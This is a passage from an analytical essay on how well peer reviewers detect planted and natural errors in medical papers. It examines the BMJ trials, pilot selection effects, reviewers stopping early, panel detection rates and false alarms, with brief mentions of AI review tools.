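The *Annals* reviewers found 34% of the major errors but 28% of all 23 errors, because they found a smaller share of the minor errors, which outnumbered the major ones. The BMJ's 1998 experiment did not separate its eight weaknesses into major and minor, so it is unclear which of these figures to compare its result with.

There is no obvious way to weight the rows either. Weighting by the number of reviews would make the BMJ training trial dominate the result. Giving each row equal weight would make 16 workshop participants count as much as the 203 reviewers at *Annals*. Some reviewers may also appear twice, since *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* supplied reviewers for both the 2010 and the 2016 trials.

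## What counts as an error and how hard it is to find

The errors planted in the orthopaedic reviewers' papers were subtler than those given to the *Annals* reviewers, so the orthopaedic reviewers' low detection rates do not necessarily mean that they were worse at finding errors. A detection rate depends on the errors the experimenters chose as much as on the reviewers.

### Four types of error

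Some errors are design flaws, or mistakes in how researchers set up or ran the study. All three BMJ test papers contained biased randomisation, where something other than chance influenced who received the treatment. A reviewer can spot this in a single passage of the methods section, but only if they know the rule the researchers broke.

Recognising a contradiction between numbers takes little expertise. In the heart-failure report that Cole and colleagues gave their readers, one table lists the control group's oxygen uptake as 1546 ml/min at the start and 1539 at the end, a fall of 7, but gives the fall as 29.3. Nobody can dispute the error once it is pointed out, but finding it is tedious because a reader has to do the subtraction and has no special reason to check that number instead of the dozens around it.

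When the team inserted errors into the published articles used as BMJ test papers, the edits also created some unintended inconsistencies. The detection rate covers only the 14 errors on the team's list, so a reviewer who correctly reported one of these inconsistencies did not raise it.

A paper can report its methods and results correctly and still draw a conclusion that the results don't support. Two thirds of the propranolol paper's reviewers did not notice that its conclusion was unsupported. Experts may disagree about milder cases, such as a conclusion that is slightly too confident.

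An omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, so a reviewer has to remember what the paper should contain or work through a checklist. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, the planted errors broke reporting guidelines. The simplest way to break a guideline is to delete something it requires, such as the account of how patients were allocated to groups. A reviewer who notices the omission still can't tell whether the trial was badly run or only badly described.

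### How the BMJ team set the difficulty

The BMJ team tried out its first test paper on three editors and two postgraduate students. The team removed the errors that all five missed, then voted on which of the remaining errors were major.

This made sense for a trial of reviewer training. An error that nobody can find can't reveal a difference between trained and untrained reviewers, and it takes up space in the paper. The orthopaedic trial with the famous authors had this problem.

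But the pilot also raises the detection rate, because errors that nobody notices never enter the denominator. If each reader has a chance p of noticing an error, independently of the others, the chance that it survives a pilot with five readers is

**1 − (1 − p)⁵**

Suppose that experimenters draft a paper with 18 errors, of which six are hard to find, six are moderately hard and six are easy:

| Chance that a reader notices the error | Errors in the draft | Chance of surviving the pilot | Errors expected to remain |
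|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 23% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 6 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 60% | 6 | 99% | 5.9 |

Reviewers would find an average of 32% of the errors in the draft. After the pilot, the same reviewers would find about 42% of the remaining errors, because most of the hard ones would be gone. The BMJ team had no similar rule for removing errors that were too easy, so an error that all five readers noticed could stay in.

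These numbers are illustrative, and the real effect may have been smaller. Editors checking a draft for errors may notice more than ordinary reviewers do, in which case more of the hard errors would have survived. The team piloted only the first paper, so the effect on the other two depends on how closely their errors followed the first paper's. Untrained reviewers found 29%, 24% and 30% of the major errors in the three papers, which doesn't suggest that the piloted paper was much easier than the other two.

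The vote also affects the familiar figure of about three in nine, because that figure covers only major errors. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor ones, so a different vote could have changed the figure even if the reviews had stayed the same. The voters also chose only from errors that at least one of the five pilot readers had noticed, so a serious flaw that all five missed could not be classed as major.

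### Which errors BMJ reviewers reported

In all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. According to Schroter and colleagues, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers presumably recommended rejection because they had noticed it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how far this one error affected the average. About 68% of reviewers recommended rejecting paper 1. If 60% of them and 40% of the others mentioned biased randomisation, the share of all reviewers who did so was

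**0.68 × 60% + 0.32 × 40% = 54%**

Reviewers mentioned an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in paper 1, or 29%. Leaving out biased randomisation would have lowered the rate to 26%, or about 2.04 of the other eight. If all nine errors had been as noticeable as biased randomisation, the rate would have been about 54%, with the same reviewers and the same definition of a major error.

Biased randomisation is probably the best-known mistake in clinical trials, and courses and checklists on assessing trials cover it. Reviewers were worst at detecting errors about the study's context, such as how it relates to earlier research and whether there was a good reason to do it. To find such an error, a reviewer may need to know the literature or look it up, since the paper can be internally consistent.

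In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur similarly distinguishes errors in a study, which statistical analysis can reveal, from errors in the "mental model", the background knowledge and beliefs on which the study rests. Arthur thinks effective peer review should detect both. But deciding that a field's beliefs are wrong takes far more judgement than recognising biased randomisation.

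Background beliefs affect how likely a positive result is to be true. Suppose a well-run trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of a false positive for one that doesn't. If half of the treatments tested in the field work, 94% of the positive results will be true. If only one in 20 works, 46% will be. A reviewer could check every detail of the trial, find no fault, and still be badly wrong about whether to believe the result.

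### Natural discrepancies in a published trial

The heart-failure report gives some idea of how well people find errors that nobody planted, when no pilot has removed the hard ones. Cole and colleagues invited 343 people in seven countries, at conferences and workplaces, and 260 agreed to take part. Searching tables and figures for discrepancies is easier than writing a full review.

On average, each reader found 1.8 of the 39 discrepancies (4.7%), and 161 readers (62%) found none. The 99 who found at least one averaged 4.8 (12%). One reader found 26, two thirds of the total, so someone who searched well could find most of the discrepancies.

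Some discrepancies were much easier to find than others. Readers most often noticed that the treatment and control groups differed significantly at the start in ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, but 82% missed even this. Nobody noticed that the report implied that a patient had a negative score on the New York Heart Association's scale of heart failure, which runs from 1 to 4. In another type of discrepancy, patients recorded in the survival analysis as dead or out of contact later came back for check-ups.

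The BMJ team's pilot rule would have removed most of these discrepancies. With five readers chosen at random from the 260, even the easiest discrepancy would have had a 37% chance of being missed by all five. On average, no more than about eight of the 39 would have remained, mostly the easier ones. The difference between 4.7% and the BMJ's 29% therefore partly reflects how the two lists were compiled.

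It also reflects who the readers were and how they did the task. Half were medical students, and only 37% had ever published a paper. Among those who gave a time, the median was 20 minutes, whereas reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper. Only 78 readers (30%) described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Many said they had been looking for possible conclusions or comparing the two groups, despite their instructions.

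These weaknesses don't fully explain the low detection rate. Even if those 78 readers had made all 474 finds, their rate would have been only 16%. The readers most like journal reviewers, who had published research and spent at least the median time, found 11.5%, well under half the BMJ's rate. Readers who were not medical students did better than medical students, but the median in both groups was zero.

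The scoring was also generous, because a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table received credit for all discrepancies of that type in that table. Cole and colleagues expect people to notice even fewer discrepancies when nobody has told them to look.

The researchers changed their list of discrepancies after the readers had finished. The original list included more cases in which a statistically significant change lacked the asterisk that the report used to mark such changes. The journal's reviewers agreed that these were serious problems but pointed out that many did not fit the definition of a discrepancy. Cole and colleagues accepted that it was unfair to expect readers to report those cases and removed them. They also dropped a survival curve that could not have come from the software named in the report, because recognising this took specialist knowledge.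 Both decisions were reasonable, but they changed the denominator of the detection rate while the readers' work stayed the same.

### How common natural errors are

Few published trials have close to 39 discrepancies. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted reports with 50 unretracted ones. The unretracted reports contained 131 discrepancies, an average of 2.6 per report, but the median was zero. The retracted reports averaged 7.0, with a median of 4. Cole and colleagues chose an extreme case so that readers would have plenty to find. They suspect readers would have found fewer discrepancies in a more typical paper, though the share found might have been higher or lower.

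Omissions are more common. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, two experienced assessors checked nine areas of reporting in each of 119 manuscripts. They judged the reporting inadequate in 421 of the 1,071 cases (39%), or about 3.5 per manuscript. Many omissions survive peer review. *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* examined 51 consecutive trials that the BMJ published in 2006 and found that 57% did not describe the treatment well enough for anyone to replicate it. Reviewers may have noticed some of these gaps and asked for details that the authors never supplied.

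Reviewers' detection rate for natural omissions seems closer to their rate for minor planted errors than to their rate for major ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found a fifth of natural omissions, and BMJ reviewers found 17% to 22% of minor planted errors. The similarity may be a coincidence, since minor errors aren't necessarily omissions.

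### From test papers to ordinary submissions

Before authors submit a manuscript, they and their colleagues usually read it several times and correct the natural errors they notice. The BMJ team's pilot did the opposite, removing the planted errors that its readers missed.

Suppose that five co-authors read the draft with 18 errors from the earlier example, notice errors at the same rates as other readers and correct each one they notice. On average, fewer than six errors would remain, about four in five of them hard to find, and reviewers would detect only 10% of the remaining errors. The detection rate after the experimenters' pilot was 42%, although both papers started with the same errors and went to the same reviewers.

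Real authors are less thorough, and they can't correct everything they notice. They can fix a wrong subtraction or add a missing detail, but they can't randomise patients properly once the trial is over. Authors who don't understand why their design is flawed won't notice the problem however often they reread the manuscript. Ordinary submissions may therefore contain design flaws as easy to find as the BMJ's, but their remaining contradictions are probably harder to find than those an experimenter would plant.

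This rules out using the BMJ's rate to estimate how many errors a manuscript contains. If a reviewer reports three errors, the best estimate of the total is six if the manuscript's errors are all as easy to find as biased randomisation was in paper 1, and 64 if they are all like the discrepancies in the heart-failure report. The BMJ's rate would give about ten in either case. It also can't be used to estimate how many published papers are wrong, because that depends on how many submissions have serious errors as well.

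The experiments show that an editor should take little reassurance from a review that doesn't mention a particular error. Suppose one in ten submitted trials has biased randomisation, 54% of reviewers would report it, and none would report it when it was absent. If a reviewer doesn't mention it, the chance that the trial has this flaw falls from 10% to about 5%. For an equally common contradiction that only 4.7% of reviewers would report, the chance falls only to 9.6%.

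## Noticing an error and reporting it

A review may fail to mention an error because the reviewer didn't notice it, or noticed it and left it out. Both count as misses in the detection rate, since the raters see only the written review. If reviewers leave out much of what they notice, the detection rate understates how good they are at finding errors.

A reviewer may notice an error but not report it because it seems trivial or uncertain. If a paper is very bad, as the BMJ's test papers were, reviewers may also see little point in listing its other flaws once they have found one that rules out publication.

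### Greenhalgh's three fatal flaws

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at the University of Oxford, says that she listed only some of the flaws she had noticed when she reviewed a paper in the BMJ's 1998 experiment. After Smith described the experiment in *Times Higher Education*, a magazine about universities, Greenhalgh (2015) recalled her review in a letter to the magazine, *Peer review not yet sunk*. She had told the BMJ that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of them and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked.

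Greenhalgh did not know at the time that the paper was part of an experiment. This is consistent with Greenhalgh having been in group 5, the only one of the five groups that the researchers had not told about the study.

She is sure that many other reviewers also sent a quick paragraph recommending rejection and went back to their day jobs. More broadly, she objects that the BMJ's staff saw reviewing as the technical task of spotting errors, whereas she sees it as a scholarly task of interpretation and judgement. An editor can act on a reviewer's judgement that a paper is beyond repair, but that judgement adds nothing to a count of planted errors. She also objects that such experiments remove peer review from its social context. In everyday reviewing, for example, an editor who wants more detail can ask the reviewer for it.

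Smith's account of the BMJ supports her on one point. He writes that the journal usually sent a paper to only one reviewer, and that if the reviewer gave cogent reasons against publication, the journal rejected the paper and sent the comments to the authors. A reviewer who expected this could reasonably think that reporting three fatal flaws was enough.

Stopping early does have a drawback, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. Smith reports that Stephen Lock, his predecessor as editor of the BMJ, followed up studies the journal had rejected and found that most were eventually published. If a review lists three of a paper's eight flaws, the next journal may receive a paper that still has the other five. But Lock also found that most authors had ignored the reviewers' suggestions, so a longer list might not have helped much.

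### Smith's case against peer review

In a 2015 article first published as "Ineffective at any dose?", Smith argues that science relies on peer review out of faith, without evidence that it works. Besides the planted errors, he cites a 2007 review by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers all the available evidence on medical questions, which found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of research. He adds that reviewers agree on whether to publish a paper little more often than they would by chance, and that peer review is slow, expensive and biased. He would publish everything online and let readers decide what matters.

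Smith makes a similar case in his 2006 essay, arguing that peer review is poor at detecting gross defects and almost useless against fraud, because reviewers trust that authors did what they say they did. Peer review may not even be necessary for choosing papers. Lock once decided by himself which of a series of submissions he would publish, then put them all through the usual process, and the two selections differed little.

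In his published reply to Greenhalgh, Smith calls her objection a small technical point about one study and says it would not refute his wider argument even if she were right. He says she has no evidence that other reviewers did the same, that as far as he can remember she is wrong, and that the BMJ did similar studies more than once. He also denies that the journal saw reviewing as a technical task, and says that most of the discussion of papers was about interpretation, as were some of the planted errors. He accepts that peer review is hard to study and suggests that Greenhalgh design something better.

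Smith is right that Greenhalgh can speak only for herself, but his recollection isn't much better evidence. Repeating the experiment doesn't resolve her objection either, because the later experiments also scored what reviewers wrote. If reviewers generally stop early on bad papers, every repetition with a bad paper will produce a low count.

He has a stronger case on interpretation. Martyn, one of the researchers who ran the 1998 experiment, later wrote about it in *Peer review: some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor says that the planted errors concerned method, analysis and interpretation. A reviewer therefore needed some scholarly judgement to find them all, but still got no credit for a sound verdict on the whole paper.

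### How much stopping could explain

If all three of the fatal flaws Greenhalgh reported were among the eight planted errors, she found 38% of them, well above the average of 25%, or two errors. Stopping early could explain that average only if many reviewers stopped after one or two errors. It can't easily explain the reviewers who reported none, and Martyn's editor says there were quite a lot of them. Some may have condemned the paper in general terms without naming a specific fault, but such a review gives the editor very little useful information.

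Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers in the training trial may also have stopped early, which could have lowered the measured detection rate substantially. Suppose every reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing each of a paper's nine major errors, independently of the others, and stops reporting errors after three. On average, they would notice 3.6 errors but report only 2.7, so the measured detection rate would be 30% instead of 40%. About 77% of them would reach three errors and, presumably, recommend rejection.

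These results are close to those for paper 1, where reviewers reported an average of 2.58 errors and about 68% recommended rejection. The averages are therefore compatible with many reviewers stopping early.

The spread of the counts is not compatible with everyone stopping at three. If no review had mentioned more than three errors, an average of 2.58 would allow a standard deviation of at most

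**√((3 − 2.58) × 2.58) = 1.04 errors**

The actual standard deviation was 1.9, so some reviewers must have listed more than three. Reviewers may still have stopped at different points, some after one serious flaw and others after five.

### Reviewers who did not recommend rejection

Reviewers who did not recommend rejection provide a better test. William Gunn, a reader commenting under Smith's article, pointed out that they would not have had the same reason to stop as those who recommended rejection, yet they found fewer errors. Schroter and colleagues found that, on each paper in the training trial, fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

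A reviewer who stops early because a paper is beyond saving will recommend rejecting it, so reviewers who didn't recommend rejection can't have stopped for that reason. If anything, they had more reason to be thorough, because authors revise a paper by working through the reviewers' comments, and any error the reviewers leave out may end up in print.

About 32% of the reviewers of paper 1 did not recommend rejection, and more than 60% of those reviewers did not mention the biased randomisation, which was the paper's most commonly reported error. So at least 19% of all the reviewers (0.32 × 60%) did not report it, and Greenhalgh's explanation doesn't apply to them.

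Gunn suggests that some reviewers may have stopped for another reason, having already listed enough major errors to ask for a revised version. This might account for some unreported errors, but probably not for the biased randomisation, which should be near the top of any list because the authors can't correct it by rewriting the paper. Other reviewers may have noticed how the researchers allocated the patients but thought it unimportant, and so failed to recognise the error. That would help an editor no more than if they had overlooked the passage.

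The comparison is weaker evidence about the reviewers who recommended rejection. Finding serious errors is a good reason to reject a paper, so reviewers who find few errors will tend not to recommend rejection, whether or not anyone stops early. Those who recommended rejection reported more errors, but they may still have left out some that they noticed.

The published averages do limit how many errors they reported. They made up 68% of the reviewers of paper 1. Even if the other 32% had reported nothing at all, the average for those who recommended rejection could not have been higher than

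**2.58 / 0.68 = 3.8 errors**

That is 42% of the nine major errors, and the true average was lower because the other reviewers also reported some. Reviewers who recommended rejection did not report at least 58% of the major errors on average, and nobody knows how many of these they had noticed.

The 1998 experiment allows another, weaker test. Reviewers who saw the authors' names were probably more likely to recommend rejection than those who did not, so they should have reported fewer errors if rejecting a paper led many reviewers to cut their lists short. Godlee and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of errors reported. They chose at random which reviewers saw the names, so differences in skill are unlikely to have hidden a large effect, but the difference in recommendations was uncertain.

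People also report few errors when they don't have to justify a verdict on the paper. Cole and colleagues asked readers only to search a heart-failure report for discrepancies, and the readers found 4.7% of them. Stopping early on bad papers may lower the BMJ's detection rate by several percentage points, but it is unlikely to be the main reason reviewers report so few errors.

### Reporting the errors and rejecting the paper

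In *Classical peer review*, Smith (2010) lists separate aims of peer review: selecting what to publish, improving it, detecting errors and detecting fraud. A reviewer can help an editor select papers without listing many errors. According to Schroter and colleagues, all three test papers should have been rejected, so the training trial also measures how often reviewers gave the right recommendation.

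The table omits trained reviewers from papers 2 and 3, because they recommended rejection more often.

| Test paper | Major errors reported | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all reviewers) | 29% | 68% |
| 2 (untrained only) | 24% | 76% |
| 3 (untrained only) | 30% | 74% |

Reviewers reported less than a third of the major errors, yet more than two thirds of the reviewers gave the right recommendation. They reported the smallest share of errors in paper 2 but were most likely to recommend rejecting it. Rejections rose after paper 1 partly because some reviewers dropped out. Of those who continued, 70% had already recommended rejecting paper 1.

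Some of the other reviewers may also have thought poorly of the papers. They could recommend publication with no revision, minor revision or major revision, or choose "other". Major revision is the wrong advice for a trial with biased randomisation, but it would have warned the editor of a serious problem.

Another reader who commented under Smith's article counted about 1,000 recommendations to reject the three papers and 300 to accept them. The reader thought the researchers should have concentrated on how the reviewers who wanted to accept the papers had missed the problems. This is sensible for an editor choosing what to publish. A reviewer who finds two of a hopeless paper's nine errors and recommends rejection has done little harm, whereas one who finds four and recommends minor revision may help to get it published.

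At the BMJ, papers that survived external review faced further checks. Smith explains that the editors first discussed them at a weekly meeting. If the editors still thought a paper publishable, it went to a committee that included a statistician and two outside members, usually practising doctors. Everyone on the committee was supposed to have read every word of the paper.

A rejection rate of about 70% may also overstate how well the reviewers did. The BMJ published only about 8% of the papers it received, so its reviewers may have been used to recommending rejection. The trial did not include a version of each paper without the planted errors, so we can't tell how many reviewers recommended rejection because of those errors. If 60% of reviewers had recommended rejecting a sound version of paper 1, the errors would have changed the advice of only about one reviewer in twelve, compared with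 nearly half if 20% had done so.

### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could test directly whether reviewers stop once they have found enough faults to reject a paper. They would make two versions of a test paper with the same eight major errors, and add biased randomisation to only one. They would then assign reviewers to a version at random. Half of the reviewers of each version would receive the journal's usual guidance. The researchers would tell the other half that the editor had already made a decision and wanted a complete list of faults for the authors, so these reviewers would have no reason to stop early.

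The researchers would then count only the eight errors that both versions share. The averages below are invented to show what three explanations predict:

| Explanation | Biased randomisation, usual guidance | Biased randomisation, full list requested | Sound randomisation, usual guidance | Sound randomisation, full list requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop after a fatal flaw | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
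| Reviewers don't notice the errors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewers do more whenever an editor asks for more | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If reviewers stop looking for errors after finding a fatal flaw, asking them for a full list should help mainly when the paper has a fatal flaw. The eight errors shared by both versions would have to be serious enough to matter, but none could be serious enough to decide the verdict, or reviewers of the version without a fatal flaw would stop early too.

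With a standard deviation of 1.9 errors, as in the training trial, the researchers would need about 113 reviews in each of the four groups, or about 450 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the first row. The BMJ received more than that for paper 1, with 522 reviews.

This would show whether reviewers withhold errors, but not how many they notice. To estimate that, the researchers could wait until each reviewer had submitted a review, then send them a set of passages from the paper, some with planted errors and some sound. Reviewers would say which passages had troubled them when they first read the paper. The sound passages would show how often people claim doubts they never had. If reviewers picked 60% of the passages with errors and 20% of the sound ones, they would have noticed about half of the errors, because 50% + (50% × 20%) = 60%. This would probably be an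 overestimate, since an error that a reviewer missed may look more familiar than a sound passage once someone points to it.

The researchers should also warn reviewers that they may receive a test paper, as the orthopaedic journals did. Martyn's editor says a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters when the BMJ revealed what it had done in 1998.

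## Panels of reviewers and false alarms

An editor who receives several reviews of a manuscript usually learns of more errors than the average reviewer mentions. The gain is larger when the reviewers find different errors than when they find the same ones.

### How much a panel finds

Suppose that every error is equally hard to find, so that each reviewer has the same chance p of reporting it, and that the reviewers work independently. One reviewer misses a given error with probability 1 − p, and k reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of errors that at least one of them reports is then

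**panel rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Reviewers of paper 1 in the BMJ training trial found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 28.7%. If each reviewer independently had that chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together find 64% of the errors (1 − 0.713³), more than twice what one finds.

Now suppose the errors are not equally hard. Each reviewer has a 57.4% chance of finding each error in one half of the list, and nobody finds any in the other half. The average reviewer still finds 28.7% of the errors, but three reviewers together find 92% of the easy half and none of the rest, or 46% overall.

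| Reviewers | Panel rate, equally hard errors | Panel rate, half never found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% |
| 3 | 64% | 46% |
| 5 | 82% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

For a given average, variation in difficulty always lowers the panel rate. A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one missed, and those are mostly hard ones that the second will probably miss too. With two reviewers, the loss is exactly the variance of p across the errors. In the example the variance is 0.082, which accounts for the drop from 49% to 41%.

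The BMJ's published results imply that three randomly chosen reviewers would together find between about 49% and 64% of the errors in paper 1, and two would find between about 42% and 49%. About 54% of reviewers mentioned biased randomisation, the most commonly reported error, so no other error can have had a higher rate. The lower figures assume the most uneven detection rates consistent with that maximum and the average of 2.58 errors found per reviewer, which are four errors at 54%, one at 42% and four that nobody reports.

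These limits hold even though some BMJ reviewers were much better than others. If 30% of the reviewers in a journal's pool would report a given error, three picked at random will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), whether the 30% are experts or happened to be paying attention. Differences in skill do make panels less predictable, since an editor may by chance get three weak reviewers for the same paper.

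### Shared blind spots

Editors do not pick reviewers at random, and the formula overestimates how many errors a panel will catch if they pick people who tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of a journal's reviewers are trained in statistics and have a 50% chance of reporting a particular statistical error, while the other half never report it. Two reviewers picked at random will catch the error 44% of the time. If the editor always picks two people with the same background, the rate falls to 38%, because half of the pairs have no chance of catching it. Picking one reviewer from each group raises the rate to 50%.

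A feature of the manuscript, such as a positive result, can also affect every reviewer at once. In the antibiotic trial that Emerson and colleagues invented, reviewers found 8% of the planted errors when the results were positive and 17% when they were not. If all the errors were equally hard to find, three reviewers would find 23% of them in the positive version and 43% in the other. A larger panel would find more errors in both versions, but the positive result could still affect every member.

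Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that reviewers who see the same AI assessment of a manuscript may also make the same errors and look into the same questions. Giving the assessment to only one of two reviewers can be better, because the other still investigates independently. AI systems also share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, pooled the reports of several systems and found that together they missed seven of 100 planted errors, all of them omissions.

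### Evidence from actual panels

The journal experiments with planted errors reported averages per reviewer, so a panel's detection rate has to be calculated. The small workshop experiment allows an estimate because its organisers published separate detection rates for the five errors that participants found most often. Three reviewers with those rates would find between 53% and 78% of the eight planted errors, depending on how often participants found the other three. The formula that treats all errors as equally hard to find would give between 70% and 83%.

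Software engineers have tested panels more directly through N-fold inspection, in which several teams separately check a system's written requirements before programmers build it. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults. They confirmed that inspections find a low share of the faults and that repeating them with more teams helps, and found that some classes of fault were harder to find than others. Reported figures for the method are 35% for one team of three inspectors and up to 78% for nine teams. If all the faults had been equally hard to find, nine independent teams would have found 98%.

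The heart-failure report is a more extreme case. By the formula, 260 readers who each find 4.7% of the discrepancies would almost certainly find all 39 between them, but one discrepancy on Cole and colleagues' list went unnoticed.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* provides the best evidence on natural errors. The study merged all the first-round reviews of each of 119 trial reports, with an average of 2.5 reviewers per report, and counted a problem as found if any reviewer had raised it. The panels identified 80 of 421 cases of inadequate reporting (19%). If the cases were equally hard to spot and the reviewers independent, a single reviewer would have identified about 8%. That is well below the 17% to 22% of minor planted errors that individual BMJ reviewers found, although those errors were different kinds of fault.

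### Precision and recall

A panel's list of errors is less useful if many of the entries are wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers, uses two standard measures. Recall is the proportion of a paper's mistakes that the checker finds, and precision is the proportion of the issues it flags that are actual mistakes. The detection rate in a planted-error experiment is recall for the planted errors alone.

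Suppose two reviewers read the same test paper, which has nine planted errors and, for simplicity, no others. An editor needs 20 minutes to check each of their criticisms.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors reported | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 12 |
| Recall | 3/9 = 33% | 3/9 = 33% |
| Precision | 3/5 = 60% | 3/15 = 20% |
| Time to check the report | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 hours |

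The BMJ's method would give both reviewers the same score, although the editor spends three times as long on B's report and learns of the same number of errors.

Precision also depends on how many errors a paper contains. Suppose reviewer A next receives a manuscript with a single error, has the same one-in-three chance of reporting it, and again raises two false alarms. Over many such manuscripts, A's precision would be about 14% (0.33 real errors out of 2.33 reported), even though A works in the same way. A test paper with nine major errors therefore makes reviewers look more precise than they would be on better manuscripts. The number of false alarms per report is easier to apply to other kinds of paper, though it may also vary.

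### Why the experiments did not count false alarms

Mistaken criticisms were not a main outcome of the BMJ experiments or the *Annals* experiment. Schroter and colleagues scored the quality of reviews with a questionnaire that covered how constructive and well substantiated the comments were, so a review full of baseless complaints might have scored badly. But a low score could have many other causes, so nobody can convert it into a number of false alarms.

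Counting false alarms would have been difficult because the list of planted errors leaves out any errors already in the original papers and the inconsistencies that the BMJ team introduced by accident. If a reviewer makes nine criticisms and three match planted errors, the other six might all be correct or all be mistaken, so precision could be anything from 33% to 100%. Litvak's experiment could also measure recall but not precision, because nobody had assessed the flaws that the papers already had.

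Treating every unlisted criticism as a false alarm would penalize the best reviewers. In the heart-failure report, readers found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed, and this rule would have counted both as false alarms.

Even an invented manuscript may contain unintended mistakes, so one way to identify false alarms is to have experts judge reviewers' criticisms of a paper without planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI systems on copies of papers without planted errors and asked a panel which of their criticisms were clearly false. The panel could also call a criticism ambiguous, which is sensible because many reasonable objections are matters of opinion. The same procedure would work for human reviewers, but it would take a great deal of expert time.

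### False alarms in ordinary reviews

Two studies of ordinary journal reviews give an idea of how often human reviewers are mistaken, and at first sight they disagree badly.

The study of 119 trial reports could count false alarms because its assessors had judged the same nine areas of reporting in every manuscript. The 1,071 judgements divide as follows:

| | Reporting inadequate | Reporting adequate |
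|---|---|---|
| Reviewers raised a concern | 80 | 131 |
| Reviewers raised no concern | 341 | 519 |

Of the reviewers' 211 concerns, 80 were about inadequately reported areas, a precision of 38%. They raised concerns about 19% of the inadequate areas and 20% of the adequate ones, so a concern was almost no help to the editor in judging whether the reporting was inadequate. Someone who complained about all nine areas of every manuscript would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 39%.

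However, the assessors called reporting inadequate only if it would be a real barrier to including the trial in a systematic review, so a reviewer who asked for a smaller but useful detail may have been counted as raising a false alarm. The reviewers also had many other things to consider, and nobody had asked them to check these nine areas. But when the assessors later re-examined their verdicts on every supposed false alarm, including those from another group of reviewers in the study, they changed only eight of 372.

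Reviewers did better at judging whether the authors had changed the trial's main outcome after registering it, one of the nine areas. They noticed only four of the 36 cases but wrongly suspected a change in only two of the other 83 manuscripts. A reviewer has to compare the paper with the trial's registry entry to raise this concern, and few people who do so will report a difference that doesn't exist.

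Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms in the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as correct if it was clearly stated and the problem it described existed in the paper. On average, 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best-rated human reviewer were correct, compared with 79% from the worst-rated. Human reviews contained about nine criticisms each, so a review would include roughly one incorrect criticism at the higher rate and two at the lower.

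The gap between 38% and 79% or more is largely because the studies measured different things. A request for more detail about randomisation can be a correct criticism by Kim and colleagues' definition even if the existing description is good enough for a systematic review. Their percentages are also inexact, because two scientists judging the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as they judged human reviewers' criticisms to be wrong.

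Kim and colleagues also found that one human reviewer repeats only about 26% of another's criticisms. If reviewers work independently and all problems are equally easy to notice, this overlap equals the detection rate, because a reviewer who finds 26% of all problems should also find 26% of those on a colleague's list. If some problems are easier to notice than others, the overlap is higher than the detection rate, since both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. By this reasoning, the reviewers noticed at most about a quarter of the problems that someone like them might raise, close to the BMJ's figure. But editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, which reduces the overlap, so the true detection rate could be higher.

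### Which figure to use

The average detection rate is the right figure for judging how reassuring it is when one reader, such as a colleague checking an author's draft, reports no errors. It should come with that reader's precision (the share of reported errors that are real), or the author can't tell how seriously to take the criticisms.

For a journal's screening, the panel rate for the number of reviewers the journal actually uses is more relevant than the single-reviewer rate. According to Smith, the BMJ often used only one reviewer in the 1990s, so the two rates were the same until the paper reached the editors' own meetings. The panel rate also assumes that the editor believes an error that only one reviewer reports. An editor who acts only on points that at least two of three reviewers raise will act on fewer false alarms but, if p = 0.287 and all errors are equally hard to find,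 will also act on only 20% of the errors, fewer than a single reviewer reports.

As a panel gets larger, the number of false alarms an editor has to check grows faster than the number of errors found. Suppose that each reviewer of paper 1 adds two false alarms of their own. If the nine errors are equally hard to find, three reviewers find 5.7 of them and raise six false alarms, while ten reviewers find 8.7 and raise 20. The seven extra reviewers therefore add nearly five false alarms for every additional error they find. If half of the errors are ones that nobody can find, the same seven reviewers find about a third of an additional error between them, which works out to 40 false alarms per additional error.

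## Whether training and instructions raise the detection rate

An editor can try to help each reviewer find more errors instead of adding reviewers. If a day's training or clearer instructions raise the detection rate, the BMJ's figure of about 30% is the rate for reviewers with little preparation, and better-prepared people may be able to find considerably more.

### The BMJ's workshop and self-taught package

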